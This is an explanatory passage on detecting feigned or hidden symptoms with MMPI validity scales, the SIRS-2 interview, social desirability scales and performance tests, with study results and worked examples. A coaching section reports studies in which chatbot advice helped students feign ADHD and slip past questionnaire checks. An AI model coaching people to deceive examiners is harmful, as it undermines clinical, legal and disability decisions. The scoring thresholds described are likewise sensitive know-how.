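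| Sharf and colleagues | Feigned and genuine mental disorder | Fp-r | above 0.90 |
| Sharf and colleagues | Feigned brain injury | FBS-r | 1.41 |
| Sharf and colleagues | Feigned medical complaints | Fs | 1.23 |

If scores in both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread, a scale with an effect size of 1.43 detects about 56% of exaggerators at 90% specificity, and one with an effect size of 1.08 detects about 42%. Sharf and colleagues call Fp-r highly effective, but by the benchmarks they use, an effect size of 0.90 is only moderate and "large" begins at 1.25.

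Aparcero, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Ability of MMPI-2 and MMPI-2-RF Validity Scales*, covered far more studies, 109 of the MMPI-2 and 41 of the MMPI-2-RF. Most of the older scales had larger effects than their revised versions, but the differences were no longer significant once the analysis accounted for study design and the kind of symptoms people feigned. F and Fp-r were best at detecting feigned psychiatric symptoms, and FBS and RBS did better with exaggerated medical ones. F can do well despite its weakness because that weakness shows mainly when the genuine responders are very ill, and not every study compares exaggerators with such people.

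This weakness is serious for some patients. Sharf and colleagues found that genuine responders with major depression or somatoform disorder (persistent bodily symptoms without an adequate medical explanation) had average T scores above 80 on F-r, FBS-r and RBS. In the somatoform group, one standard deviation above the average F-r score was 115. If the scores followed a normal curve, about one in six of these patients would score above 115. In their view, a limit as high as 120 would therefore wrongly fail only a small number of genuine patients. *Relationship between subjective cognitive concerns and objective neurocognitive performance* uses 120 as the limit for "definite" over-reporting on F-r, and 100 on the other four scales.

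Such high limits help keep genuine patients from being flagged but let many exaggerators pass. Ingram and Ternes found a much smaller gap between honest and malingering groups than the traditional cut scores imply. Their results depended on the comparison group and on whether a study used real examinees or people told to fake. FBS-r and RBS were the least affected by these differences.

A high score on one scale also doesn't reliably show what the person is exaggerating. Sharf and colleagues reported that Fs, at its cut scores, detected 74% of people feigning mental disorders but only 43% of those feigning medical complaints, the group Wygant and colleagues designed it to detect. If the warehouse worker fails Fs, the psychologist has reason to doubt his whole account, not only his physical complaints.

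In *The MMPI-2-RF over-reporting scales in clinical practice*, Ingram, Parkman and colleagues criticise both MMPI-2-RF meta-analyses, including Ingram's earlier one, for mixing real examinees with people told to fake. They also object that Sharf's group used a fixed-effect model, which assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. That assumption is hard to believe when some participants feign psychosis and others back pain. Ingram and Parkman's analysis included only real examinees whom researchers had classified with confidence as honest or feigning. Even in this group, feigners' average scores tended to fall below the recommended limits. They conclude that someone who exceeds those limits is probably over-reporting, but that the scales are likely to miss many feigners.

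Most of those examinees were disability claimants or people involved in lawsuits, who have more reason to exaggerate pain or memory loss than psychosis. Ingram and colleagues therefore consider Fp-r inadequately tested in all the MMPI-2-RF meta-analyses up to that time, although it had the largest effect in one of them. The MMPI-3 adds some uncertainty. Only FBS and RBS, of its validity scales, kept exactly the same items, and even on those two the same answers can produce a different T score because the reference group is new.

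## How do structured interviews such as the SIRS-2 detect feigning?

A person can exaggerate without claiming any rare symptoms. If the warehouse worker says that he feels low, sleeps badly and can't concentrate, an infrequency scale will detect little because these complaints are all common. He may still reveal the exaggeration by saying yes to nearly every problem the psychologist names and calling most of them unbearable. The Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms (SIRS) measures this kind of excess as well as rare symptoms. The psychologist reads out fixed questions, mostly about psychological problems, and scores each answer. The second edition, the SIRS-2 (2010), has the same questions as the 1992 original but different rules for drawing a conclusion from the scores.

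### Unlikely and amplified presentation

In *Assessment of Malingering*, Richard Rogers (2011), the psychologist who led the development of both editions of the SIRS, sorts the methods for detecting feigned mental disorder into two families. Some methods look for unlikely presentation, or reports that genuine patients almost never give, so their mere presence suggests feigning. Other methods look for amplified presentation, or reports that genuine patients do give but that are too numerous or too intense.

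The simplest sign of unlikely presentation is a rare symptom, one that usually no more than 5% to 10% of patients have. The Fp scale of the MMPI uses the same idea. Absurd symptoms are so outlandish that even very disturbed patients hardly ever claim them. An invented example is "Do street lamps copy your handwriting at night?" Researchers also look for pairs of problems that are common separately but seldom occur together, as in "Do your feet itch whenever you feel guilty?" The most useful pairs are highly correlated among people who feign and uncorrelated among patients.

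Someone who amplifies their symptoms may say yes to almost everything, describe a large share of the symptoms as unbearable, or claim many of the symptoms the public associates with madness. Rogers warns that counting symptoms works only when the questions cover a wide range of disorders. On a questionnaire about depression alone, a severely depressed patient could truthfully say yes to nearly every item.

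People who feign may also act out popular misconceptions about mental illness, and the MMPI-2 has a scale for these. In a 2003 meta-analysis of 65 feigning studies that Rogers summarises, this scale had an effect size of 2.08, close to the 2.02 for Fp. The old F scale had the largest effect, 2.52. Rogers counts F as a measure of amplified presentation because its items are rare among healthy people but not among patients. Researchers had used cut scores for F ranging from 8 to 30 items, so it was hard for a psychologist to know which one to apply to a particular patient.

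### What the interview asks

The SIRS-2 has 172 questions and takes 30 to 40 minutes, according to the publisher's page, PAR's *Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms, 2nd Edition*. The psychologist asks 32 of the questions twice. Most answers score 0 for "no", 1 for "yes" or 2 for a problem the person calls unbearable.

The conclusion depends mainly on eight primary scales, which Tylicki (2016) describes in *Comparability of SIRS and SIRS-2 Classifications with External Response Bias Criteria*. The table lists each scale with average scores from *Detection of malingering* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2013), which tested a Chinese translation on three groups of 40 people: healthy students who answered honestly, psychiatric inpatients who answered honestly, and healthy students who pretended to be mentally ill.

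| Primary scale | Family | What raises the score | Honest students | Honest inpatients | Feigning students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare Symptoms | Unlikely | Problems that few patients have | 0.7 | 2.4 | 10.2 |
| Symptom Combinations | Unlikely | Problems that seldom occur together | 1.1 | 4.3 | 11.7 |
| Improbable or Absurd Symptoms | Unlikely | Outlandish claims | 0.8 | 1.3 | 9.3 |
| Reported vs. Observed Symptoms | Either | Claims that clash with what the interviewer sees | 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
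| Blatant Symptoms | Amplified | Obvious signs of mental disorder | 0.6 | 8.7 | 18.5 |
| Subtle Symptoms | Amplified | Problems that sound like everyday ones | 2.2 | 8.1 | 13.9 |
| Selectivity of Symptoms | Amplified | Number of problems claimed, out of 32 | 3.3 | 11.0 | 18.4 |
| Severity of Symptoms | Amplified | Number of problems called unbearable, out of 32 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 6.8 |

Reported vs. Observed Symptoms compares what a person says about their movements and speech with what the interviewer sees during the interview. A man gets a point if he says that he can't sit still and then sits motionless for half an hour. Tylicki lists the scale with the unlikely presentations, although it could also count as amplified, because the man reports more than anyone can see. The averages support her classification, since the inpatients scored almost as low on the scale as the healthy students.

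The other averages show why severely ill people are less likely to look like feigners on the unlikely scales. On each of the four amplified scales, illness alone moved the inpatients' average score about halfway from that of the honest students to that of the feigning ones. It moved the average 31% of the way on Symptom Combinations, 17% on Rare Symptoms, and only 6% on absurd symptoms. A patient with schizophrenia really has many severe and obvious symptoms, but no more reason than anyone else to claim absurd ones.

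Liu and colleagues conclude, on the contrary, that the amplified scales identified feigners better, but the effect sizes they print don't match their own averages and standard deviations. Calculated from those figures, the difference between the feigning students and the inpatients is about 3.4 standard deviations on absurd symptoms and only 1.0 on severity.

The amplified scales were more useful with real examinees. In a second study, Liu and colleagues tested 100 people at two forensic centres, 20 of whom experts had judged to be malingering after interviewing them and reading police information. These 20 averaged 4.7 on absurd symptoms, about half the feigning students' score, but 9.7 on severity, compared with the students' 6.8. They differed from the honest forensic examinees by about 2.2 standard deviations on severity but only 0.7 on odd combinations. People with a real case to win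 may avoid bizarre claims and instead insist on how badly they suffer. However, the experts may have missed more skilful feigners, so some of the "honest" group may also have been feigning.

Five supplementary scales describe other features of the answers. A person scores points for admitting that he has not been open with clinicians, reporting worries that most people have, failing very easy tasks such as rhyming, and describing symptoms with implausible precision, such as a headache that always lasts 47 minutes. The fifth scale, Inconsistency of Symptoms, counts changed answers to the repeated questions. Rogers considers inconsistency a poor sign of feigning in patients because it has many innocent causes. In the Chinese study, honest students never changed an answer, but honest forensic examinees averaged 3.9 points on this scale, not far below the suspected malingerers' 5.7.

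### From scores to a conclusion

Each primary scale has four ranges: honest, indeterminate, probable feigning and definite feigning. Under the rules of the first edition, as Tylicki sets them out, a person counted as feigning if one scale reached the definite range or three reached the probable range. If the scales were inconclusive, for example because only one or two were in the probable range, a person also counted as feigning with a total score of 76 or more.

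Requiring three scales in the probable range protects genuine patients only if the scales can produce false positives separately. If a genuine patient had a 5% chance of reaching that range on each of the eight scales, and the scales were independent, he would reach it on three or more about 0.6% of the time. But Selectivity and Severity reuse the answers to the Blatant and Subtle questions, so having many severe symptoms can raise a patient's scores on all four scales at once.

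This may help to explain why the first edition wrongly classified a relatively high number of inpatients at a Dallas trauma programme as feigning, as Rogers and his co-authors found. Most of these patients had dissociative disorders, which can involve gaps in memory and feeling detached from oneself. The finding prompted the revision, according to Palo Alto University's *SIRS-2 Not as Useful as SIRS for Identifying Feigned Psychopathology*, a summary of a later study.

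The second edition keeps the primary scales and adds further checks:

1. If one primary scale is in the definite range or three are in the probable range, the psychologist looks at the Rare Symptoms Total, a count of further rare symptoms that don't contribute to the primary scales. If this is high too, the result is feigning. If it is low, the person may end up as indeterminate or genuine.
2. If only one or two primary scales are in the probable range, the psychologist adds up Rare Symptoms, Symptom Combinations, absurd symptoms and Blatant Symptoms. This sum is the Modified Total Index. Above 45, the result is feigning. From 22 to 45 it is "indeterminate-evaluate", which means that feigning is more likely than not and the psychologist should investigate further. From 13 to 21 it is "indeterminate-general", which implies no raised likelihood of feigning.
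3. If no primary scale is in the probable range, the psychologist adds up four supplementary scales. A sum below 4 means "disengagement", and otherwise the result is genuine.

The last step addresses people who try to get through the interview by answering no to every question. Honest students in the Chinese study averaged nearly 18 points on the scale of everyday worries alone, so a person with fewer than 4 points on all four scales has denied problems that almost everyone has.

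Suppose the warehouse worker exaggerates his distress but says nothing bizarre. He scores 3 on Rare Symptoms, 5 on Symptom Combinations, 2 on absurd symptoms and 16 on Blatant Symptoms. Only two scales, Blatant Symptoms and Selectivity, are in the probable range and none is in the definite range, so he does not meet the condition in the first step. In the second step his index is 3 + 5 + 2 + 16 = 26, so the result is indeterminate-evaluate. If his total score under the first edition's rules were 80, the same answers would count as feigning.

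He would need 20 more points to be classified as feigning in the second step. Three of the four scales in the index measure unlikely presentation, as does the Rare Symptoms Total in the first step. Someone who exaggerates only common symptoms is therefore more likely to avoid a finding of feigning than under the first edition.

Scoring mistakes can also change the result. Tyner and Frederick, whose 2011 paper Tylicki cites, found 17 records in which the examiner had put at least one primary scale in the wrong range. Correcting the errors changed the overall conclusion in one case.

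### How accurate are the two editions?

PAR gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97.5% for the SIRS-2. These figures come from the test's manual, and Tylicki relays objections from the psychologists Steven Rubenzer and Gregory DeClue. The manual barely describes how anyone established who was feigning, and it leaves out people with indeterminate results, which makes the test look more accurate. Rubenzer also recalculated the share of genuine patients wrongly classified as feigning and got 3.6% instead of 2.5%.

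The manual's new scoring rules are based on 522 cases, 314 from the original studies of the first edition and 208 from traumatised inpatients. Rules that work well for these inpatients may be too lenient for defendants and claimants.

The first edition has had more independent testing. Green and Rosenfeld (2011), in *Evaluating the Gold Standard*, reviewed 26 studies and found higher sensitivity but lower specificity in the later research than the original manual reported. The test misclassified genuine patients as feigning more often than it did people without a disorder. It also distinguished feigning groups from honest ones better when the feigning group was made up of volunteers told to feign than when it was made up of real examinees suspected of malingering.

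In a 2007 prison study by Edens and colleagues, which Tylicki describes, the first edition's accuracy varied especially widely between groups. It detected 90% of inmates whom the researchers had told to fake but only 50% of those whom prison staff suspected of faking. It classified every ordinary inmate who answered honestly as genuine, but only 60% of patients whom psychiatrists considered genuinely ill. Clinicians are poor judges of credibility, so some of the suspects may have been honest and some of the patients may have been faking.

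### The dispute over the second edition

Three independent studies applied both editions' rules to the same people's answers, and all three found that the second edition classified fewer people as feigning.

Green, Rosenfeld and Belfi published the first of them in 2013. They studied 114 defendants in a psychiatric hospital and 36 volunteers offered a reward for faking without being caught. Tylicki reports that seven genuine patients had primary scale scores high enough for a finding of feigning. The new Rare Symptoms Total was designed to clear such patients, and it cleared two of them, but it also cleared two suspected feigners and three of the volunteers. The Modified Total Index did not classify anyone as feigning.

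The second study, by Tarescavage and Glassmire (2016), used the records of 263 defendants in a high-security hospital. Other tests had given strong signs of feigning in 39 of them. According to Palo Alto University, the first edition identified 34 of these 39 and the second only 21. Most disagreements between the editions were over people the first classified as feigning and the second as indeterminate. The second edition had higher specificity, but Tarescavage and Glassmire considered their group of genuine patients too poorly established to give a reliable figure. They had chosen the 39 mainly by the M-FAST, a short screening interview that uses some of the same methods as the SIRS, so both sensitivity figures may be too high, though that would not explain the gap between them.

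The third study began as Tylicki's thesis and was published in a journal in 2018. She used the new rules to rescore the answers of people whom the first edition had classified as feigning. These people came from two groups, one of 385 people with compensation or disability claims and one of 140 federal defendants.

| Result under the second edition | Claimants | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Feigning | 5 | 52 |
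| Indeterminate-evaluate | 2 | 34 |
| Indeterminate-general | 14 | 15 |
| Genuine | 16 | 4 |
| All classified as feigning by the first edition | 37 | 105 |

A second set of figures in the thesis puts one claimant in the feigning category and six under indeterminate-evaluate, although it should differ from the first set only by excluding one inconsistent protocol. Under both sets of figures, the second edition no longer classified most of the 37 as feigning.

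The drop could mean that the new rules corrected the first edition's mistakes. Tylicki argues against this using MMPI-2-RF scores. The 16 claimants whom the second edition classified as genuine had average T scores of 109 on F-r and 101 on the Response Bias Scale, and she concludes that they were over-reporting. The scores do suggest this, but some genuine patients with bodily symptoms also score above 100 on F-r, and only 5 of the 16 claimants reached 120, the level that some researchers treat as definite over-reporting. Because she started with people whom the first edition had flagged, her study could find cases that the second edition missed, but not cases that it caught and the first edition had missed.

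Rogers and colleagues (2020), in *A Detailed Analysis of SIRS Versus SIRS-2 Critiques*, objected that studies of this kind merge the SIRS-2's categories instead of following its decision rules. They argued that the results therefore don't show how well the test works when used as intended. This matters most for the indeterminate-evaluate category, which calls for further investigation and so shouldn't be counted as a failure to detect feigning. They also listed other flaws in the designs, eight in all.

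Critics of the second edition replied to each of the eight points. They accepted that the studies had limitations but pointed out that three independent groups, working in different forensic settings, had reached the same result.

Tylicki's figures suggest that the defence is much stronger for defendants than for claimants. If indeterminate-evaluate counts as a warning, the second edition still flagged 86 of the 105 defendants (82%), but only 7 of the 37 claimants (19%). The claimant count is the same in both versions of her figures. Some of the other 30 claimants may have been genuine, but it would be surprising if nearly all were.

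The type of complaint may explain the difference. The interview asks mainly about severe mental disorder, while claimants more often exaggerate pain, fatigue or memory problems. Rogers himself reports that only 4 of 42 people feigning cognitive impairment also feigned a mental disorder. A psychologist who suspects that the warehouse worker is exaggerating his memory problems would therefore learn little from a "genuine" result on the SIRS-2.

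The second edition's higher specificity makes a finding of feigning more convincing, but Tarescavage and Glassmire advise psychologists to keep treating feigning as a strong possibility after an indeterminate result, especially indeterminate-evaluate. SIRS-2 results also match M-FAST results less often than the first edition's did. In another 2016 study that Tylicki cites, 66% of patients who failed the M-FAST met the first edition's criteria for feigning, but only 42% met the second's. Psychologists can't easily go back to the first edition because its distributor has stopped selling it.

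### Coaching

Coaching people before the test, by telling them about the disorder or about the checks, can weaken all these methods. People can use a list of symptoms to decide what to claim, and information about the checks to decide what to leave out and when to stop.

Knowing the symptoms of a disorder seems to give feigners only limited protection from detection. Liu and colleagues told their feigning students about common symptoms of mental disorder, yet the students still claimed many absurd ones. By the paper's counts, the interview identified 24 of the 40 students and 17 of the 20 suspected malingerers, and classified no honest person as feigning. The paper also states a sensitivity of 20% for the students, but the counts give 60%. Liu and colleagues used the SIRS-2 but scored it by the first edition's rule of one definite or three probable scales, so we can't tell from this result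 how well the new rules detect coached examinees.

Odd combinations of symptoms should be among the hardest signs of feigning to coach someone to avoid. A person might memorise which of 30 symptoms are common, but would also need to know which of the 435 possible pairs occur together. Rogers makes the same argument for patterns across several scales. On the Personality Assessment Inventory, for example, people who feign may report far more persecution than watchfulness. This combination is uncommon in patients, but few people would think to avoid it.

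Feigners can correct an amplified presentation more easily, since they only have to claim fewer symptoms and describe them as milder. Recent studies of chatbots suggest that some people follow advice to do this. In *ChatGPT Helps Students Feign ADHD*, Fuermaier and Niesten (2025) collected students' questions about faking attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), put them to a chatbot, and condensed its answers into an information sheet. They then assigned 110 other students to answer honestly, to feign ADHD after reading a list of symptoms, or to feign it after reading the sheet. Students who read the sheet exaggerated less than those who read the list, by a small to medium margin, and the checks for feigning detected fewer of them.

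Two master's theses from the same research programme show which checks became less effective. *Can ChatGPT Help Students Feign ADHD?* (Bigeng, 2025) tested 122 students with an ADHD questionnaire and a memory task in which people repeat strings of digits. *The Role of AI-Consultation in Malingering Detection during ADHD Assessments* (Bensink, 2025) tested 92 students with the digit task and a test of attention, both of which can serve as performance validity tests.

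| Check | Thesis | Detected after a symptom list | Detected after chatbot advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare answers on the questionnaire | Bigeng | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| Inconsistent answers on the questionnaire | Bigeng | 19% | 12.5% |
| Digit task | Bigeng | 64.3% | 65% |
| Digit task and attention test together | Bensink | 75.6% | 73.3% |

The chatbot's advice appears to have helped students with the questionnaire but not with the performance tests. The evidence is thin. The largest gap between the two groups, on rare answers, was 16 of 42 students versus 7 of 40, and their symptom scores did not differ significantly. The inconsistency check detected few feigners in either group, as expected, since people who read the questions tend to answer consistently.

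Chatbots could also weaken the checks for unlikely presentation, because they can tell people which symptoms are typical. In *A Pilot Analysis Investigating the Use of AI in Malingering*, Gershan, Schoenfeld and Grabb (2025) had three forensic psychiatrists rate a chatbot's answers about psychosis, malingering and the insanity defence. The psychiatrists considered most of the answers accurate and agreed most closely on those about typical and atypical symptoms of psychosis. The researchers tested a free model in February 2024 that was not the best available even then, and current models are far more capable. They did not test whether anyone could use the answers to deceive an examiner, and none of the ADHD studies used the SIRS-2. Fuermaier and Niesten advise researchers and clinicians to be careful about sharing test materials, sample items and scoring methods.

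## How are hidden or minimised problems detected?

If the warehouse worker later applied for a job as a crane operator, he would have reason to hide the headaches and poor memory he once emphasised. The checks for exaggeration would not catch him, because he would now be reporting too few symptoms.

People have reason to under-report problems when a decision depends on their looking healthy or responsible. Job applicants are the most familiar case. In a 2011 study by König and colleagues, 47% of US applicants admitted to exaggerating their good points and 62% to playing down their bad ones. *Identifying positive impression management using the MMPI-2 and the MMPI-2-RF* (Picard, Aparcero and colleagues, 2023) also mentions fitness-for-duty evaluations, assessments before sentencing or a medical procedure, and civil commitment, in which a court decides whether to keep someone in psychiatric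 care.

Parents in custody disputes show the typical pattern. *MMPI-2-RF Profiles in Child Custody Litigants* describes Archer and colleagues' study of 344 such parents. They scored higher than the general population on both under-reporting scales, and fewer of them had high scores on the main symptom scales. The symptom scale they most often scored high on was Ideas of Persecution, perhaps because the other parent really was opposing them.

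### Claims of virtue and claims of calm

Almost everyone has told a small lie, lost patience or envied a friend. The L scale of the MMPI lists 15 common faults of this kind, and a person scores a point for each one they deny. In an invented example, they would score a point by answering "false" to "I sometimes blame others for my own mistakes". Some people can honestly deny one of these faults, but few can honestly deny most of them. L works like an infrequency scale, except that it counts claims of rare virtues instead of reports of rare symptoms.

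A wary person can see what such items are for and admit to a few faults. Meehl and Hathaway developed the K scale in the 1940s to detect subtler defensiveness, by looking for items that psychiatric patients with normal-looking test results answered differently from ordinary people. The resulting 30 items ask about adjustment and emotional control, according to *Use of mouse-tracking software to detect faking-good behavior on personality questionnaires*. An invented example is "Other people's remarks sometimes spoil my day." Someone who answers "false" is claiming to be unusually steady rather than faultless.

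A third MMPI-2 scale, Superlative Self-Presentation (S), is based on job applicants' answers. Ben-Porath and Tellegen explain that Butcher and Han chose answers that applicants gave more often than the reference group, whose members had taken the test anonymously. They assumed that the applicants were trying to look good. But job applicants may also be healthier than average, so some of the 50 items on S may reflect real health.

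For the MMPI-2-RF, Ben-Porath and Tellegen analysed the items of L, K, S and two older scales together and found two separate dimensions, virtue and adjustment. They built a 14-item scale for each, L-r for virtue and K-r for adjustment. The distinction helps because a person can claim one quality without claiming the other. A parent might claim never to have raised his voice at a child. A pilot might admit to ordinary faults but insist that nothing worries him.

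### The same answers from healthy people

Under-reporting is harder to detect than over-reporting because many people really have few problems. On the invented 20-item depression scale, the reference group averages 3 symptoms, so a severely depressed pilot who admits to 3 gets a T score of 50, the same as an average healthy person. The pilot only has to answer as he did when he was well, whereas someone who feigns depression has to guess how patients answer and may overshoot. He can be detected on the L and K scales only if he also claims more virtue or calm than healthy people do.

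The history of K shows what can go wrong. Its name stands for "correction", because Meehl and Hathaway wanted to repair defensive people's scores as well as detect them. Their method added part of the K score to five of the clinical scales, the MMPI's original symptom scales:

corrected score = symptoms reported + weight × K

The weight was 1 for two of the scales, including the one for schizophrenia, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 for the others. K rises when a person hides problems, but also when he is really well adjusted, so the correction can raise a healthy person's score as well as put back what someone else left out. The table shows an invented extreme case with a weight of 1, in which a healthy person gets the same K score as someone who hides six problems.

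| Person | Real problems | Problems reported | Corrected score if K measures only hiding | Corrected score if K also measures adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy and honest | 2 | 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Ill and honest | 8 | 8 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| Ill and hiding six problems | 8 | 2 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 + 6 = 8 |

In the last column, the correction fixes the third person's score but makes the healthy person look just as ill. No choice of weight can avoid this, because the two gave identical answers. Real K scores are less extreme, but later studies mostly found that corrected scores agreed with outside information, such as therapists' ratings, no better than uncorrected ones. The MMPI-2 kept the correction, but the MMPI-2-RF and MMPI-3, which replaced the old clinical scales, dropped it.

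### Honest people who score high on L

Some people do have uncommon virtues. Suppose the average person denies 3 of the 15 faults on L, with a standard deviation of 2. A devout woman does not drink, swear, gamble, gossip or tell white lies, and five of the items concern these habits. She truthfully denies all five and, like the average person, denies 2 of the other 10. Her score of 7 converts to a T score of 70, although she answered every item honestly.

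One defence is to set a high cutoff. *Relationship between subjective cognitive concerns and objective neurocognitive performance* classifies under-reporting as definite only when a T score is at least 80 on L-r or 70 on K-r. The devout woman would pass with the L-r cutoff of 80, but two more truthful denials would make her fail. Psychologists therefore need to ask about a person's upbringing and faith before they treat a moderately high L score as a sign of deception.

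Mistakes of this kind can affect some groups more than others. *Response bias* (2010), a commentary by a forensic psychologist, reports that members of ethnic minorities score higher on measures of favourable self-presentation, so employers who screen applicants with these measures reject qualified minority candidates more often.

### How well the scales work

Picard and colleagues pooled 27 studies (22 of the MMPI-2 and 5 of the MMPI-2-RF) that compared people presenting themselves too favourably with genuine responders. The last column of the table shows what the effect sizes would mean if scores in both groups followed a normal curve with the same spread.

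| Scale | Effect size | Under-reporters detected at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| L (MMPI-2) | 1.30 | 51% |
| S (MMPI-2) | 1.23 | 48% |
| K (MMPI-2) | 1.01 | 39% |
| K-r (MMPI-2-RF) | 1.21 | 47% |
| L-r (MMPI-2-RF) | 1.16 | 45% |

The two versions of the test did not differ significantly. All five effects are well below the 2.02 that Rogers reports for the MMPI-2's Fp scale in studies of feigning, although the effects for the MMPI-2-RF's over-reporting scales were not much larger than these five.

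Picard and colleagues advise psychologists to interpret T scores conservatively because defensive people's scores are only modestly raised. High limits therefore miss many under-reporters. If genuine responders average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, an effect size of about 1.2 puts the average under-reporter at only 62. On the same assumptions, just 3% of under-reporters would reach 80 on L-r, and 21% would reach 70 on K-r. These figures are rough because real scores don't follow a normal curve exactly, but a limit high enough to avoid flagging the devout woman clearly misses most under-reporters.

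The MMPI-3 has had less testing. In *CAT-PD and MMPI-3 Validity Scales Detect Simulated Overreporting and Underreporting*, Tartak, Emery and Simms (2025) randomly assigned 484 students and online participants to answer honestly, over-report or under-report. Everyone completed the MMPI-3 and the Comprehensive Assessment of Traits relevant to Personality Disorder (CAT-PD), a questionnaire with its own validity scales. Both kinds of faking raised scores on the scales meant to detect them, by 1.04 to 4.87 standard deviations, and both distorted the substantive scales. The two questionnaires were about equally accurate at detecting faking.

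These effects are large, but the participants were not patients, so many of those told to under-report had little to hide. The study mainly shows that the scales can distinguish healthy people who boast from healthy people who don't. An employer checking whether a crane operator has blackouts needs to distinguish ill people who deny their illness from healthy people who answer honestly, which is likely to be harder.

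### Style or substance?

Psychologists outside the clinic use similar questionnaires, called social desirability scales, to check surveys and job applications. The best known are the 33-item Marlowe-Crowne scale and the 40-item Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding. The second scores impression management (deliberately misleading others) separately from self-deceptive enhancement (sincerely thinking too well of oneself).

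Researchers disagree about what social desirability scales measure. On the "style" view, high scorers describe themselves too favourably, so their other answers need correcting or discounting. On the "substance" view, high scorers really are more honest, considerate or self-controlled than most people, and a correction would penalise them for it. *Are social desirability scales desirable?* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2021) reviews evidence for both views.

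Several experiments support the style view by showing that scores rise when people fake, but their results differ on which scales work. The results of one favour the Marlowe-Crowne scale over the Balanced Inventory, while in another only the Balanced Inventory could detect faking. Holmes, Whitman and colleagues (2024) note in *Do MMPI-3 Validity Scale Findings Generalize to Concurrently Administered Measures?* that under-reporting detected by earlier forms of the MMPI carries over to other questionnaires completed at the same time. A habit of distortion would explain this, but a truly virtuous person would also look virtuous on every questionnaire.

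Some of the best evidence that impression management scores reflect real traits, and not just a style of answering, comes from behaviour. In a 2015 study by Zettler and colleagues, high scorers cheated less than others when they had the chance. If the scale were a "lie scale", they should have cheated more. Connelly and Chang (2016) compared self-ratings with ratings by people who knew the participants, and concluded that the Balanced Inventory measures both, but traits more than style. Lanz and colleagues object that friends and relatives also tend to be too generous, which would make an inflated self-rating look accurate.

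A 2019 study by Müller and Moshagen found signs that high impression management scores reflect both exaggeration and honesty. They asked 460 people to divide money with someone else, once hypothetically and once for real. People with higher scores showed a larger gap between the two decisions, which suggests that they overstated their generosity when no money was at stake. But they also cheated less on another task.

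Lanz and colleagues tested whether social desirability scales measure distortion or virtue by pooling 41 samples, totalling 8,980 people, who had completed such a scale and played economic games that measure generosity or cooperation. They reasoned that high scorers would behave less generously if the scales measure distortion, and more generously if the scales measure virtue. The correlation between scores and behaviour was 0.04, so scores explained less than 0.2% of the variation in behaviour. It was 0.07 in hypothetical games and 0.02 in games with real money. They conclude that the scales don't clearly measure either distortion or virtue, and advise against using them.

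The result is stronger evidence against the substance view than against the style view. If high scorers were much more virtuous than others, they should have been noticeably more generous. But the style view predicts a correlation near zero if the habit of exaggerating is unrelated to how generous a person is. The players had no job or child's custody at stake, so the study can't show how the scales work when people have a strong reason to lie.

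### Does correcting for distortion improve prediction?

Psychologists who have to make a decision need to know whether a validity scale makes the other scores more accurate. It could do so in two ways. Combining it with a symptom score might predict an outcome better than the symptom score alone, as Meehl and Hathaway hoped with K. Or it might identify people whose symptom scores predict poorly, so the psychologist knows when not to rely on those scores.

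In *Evidence for response bias as a source of error variance in applied assessment* (2010), McGrath, Mitchell and colleagues looked for studies that tested either effect, and only 41 of about 4,000 candidates qualified. There were enough studies of personality assessment and workplace testing to conclude that support for such scales was weak. There were too few on emotional disorders, disability claims and forensic evaluations to conclude anything, and none came from real custody or criminal court cases. Piedmont, McCrae and colleagues had already challenged the scales in *On the invalidity of validity scales* (2000), which evaluated several types in 178 volunteers. But volunteers have little reason to distort their answers, and McCrae co-wrote one of the questionnaires in the study.

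Defenders of the scales object to how McGrath and colleagues chose their studies. Nikolova, Hendry and colleagues (2012) point out that the review excluded all simulation studies, which are the main evidence that the scales detect faking. Morey, who developed the Personality Assessment Inventory, argues in *Response bias in assessment of psychopathology* that considerable data support its scales. He also argues that the field studies do show that symptom scores predict less well in people with high bias scores.

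Simulation studies show that distorted answers can make test scores less valid. Palo Alto University's *Psychopathic Personality Inventory* summarises a study in which 384 students completed a questionnaire on psychopathic traits honestly or while under- or over-reporting. The faked scores correlated less well with other measures of psychopathy. But a study in which researchers tell people to fake can't show how many real applicants do so, or whether a high score on an under-reporting scale distinguishes them from applicants who are well adjusted.

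Field studies have the opposite weakness, since they can easily miss a real effect. Suppose a test score correlates 0.30 with job performance among honest applicants and not at all among those who under-report. In a study of 200 applicants, 20 of whom under-report, a standard significance test would detect this difference only about 23% of the time if the validity scale classified every applicant correctly, and less often with a real scale. McGrath and colleagues' weak results are therefore poor evidence that under-reporting is harmless, but they do undermine the case for adjusting scores or rejecting applicants based on a bias scale.

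A psychologist can still use L and K more cautiously. If the would-be crane operator reports no headaches and scores high on both scales, the psychologist can't rely much on his denial, but can check his medical and sick-leave records or talk to people who have worked with him. If he reports headaches despite high scores, the psychologist has more reason to believe him, because he admitted a problem while trying to look well.

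## How do performance validity tests detect feigned impairment?

All the checks so far apply to what people say about themselves. On a memory test, the warehouse worker can distort the result without claiming anything, just by giving wrong answers. Denney (2008) points out in *Negative Response Bias and Malingering during Neuropsychological Assessment in Criminal Forensic Settings* that people can hide a symptom but can't score above their real ability without cheating. Performance validity tests (PVTs) are therefore designed to detect scores that are too low to be credible.

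Brain damage and feigning can both cause a poor score on an ordinary memory test, so the score alone can't distinguish them. Most performance validity tests (PVTs) use a task that looks hard but that people with real impairment can usually do. People who feign impairment have to guess how badly a patient would perform, and they tend to score lower than real patients do.

People who feign impairment can make far more errors than people who have it. In the b Test, people go through a 15-page booklet and circle every lowercase "b" among similar symbols such as "d" and "p". Pace, Orrù and colleagues (2019), in *Malingering Detection of Cognitive Impairment With the b Test*, gave it to 21 patients with a mild decline in mental abilities, 21 healthy older people, and 21 healthy older people told to fake such a decline. Of the 255 target letters, the healthy group missed 18 on average, the patients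 34 and the feigners 185. The feigners also circled 412 wrong symbols on average, compared with 23 for the patients.

### The Test of Memory Malingering

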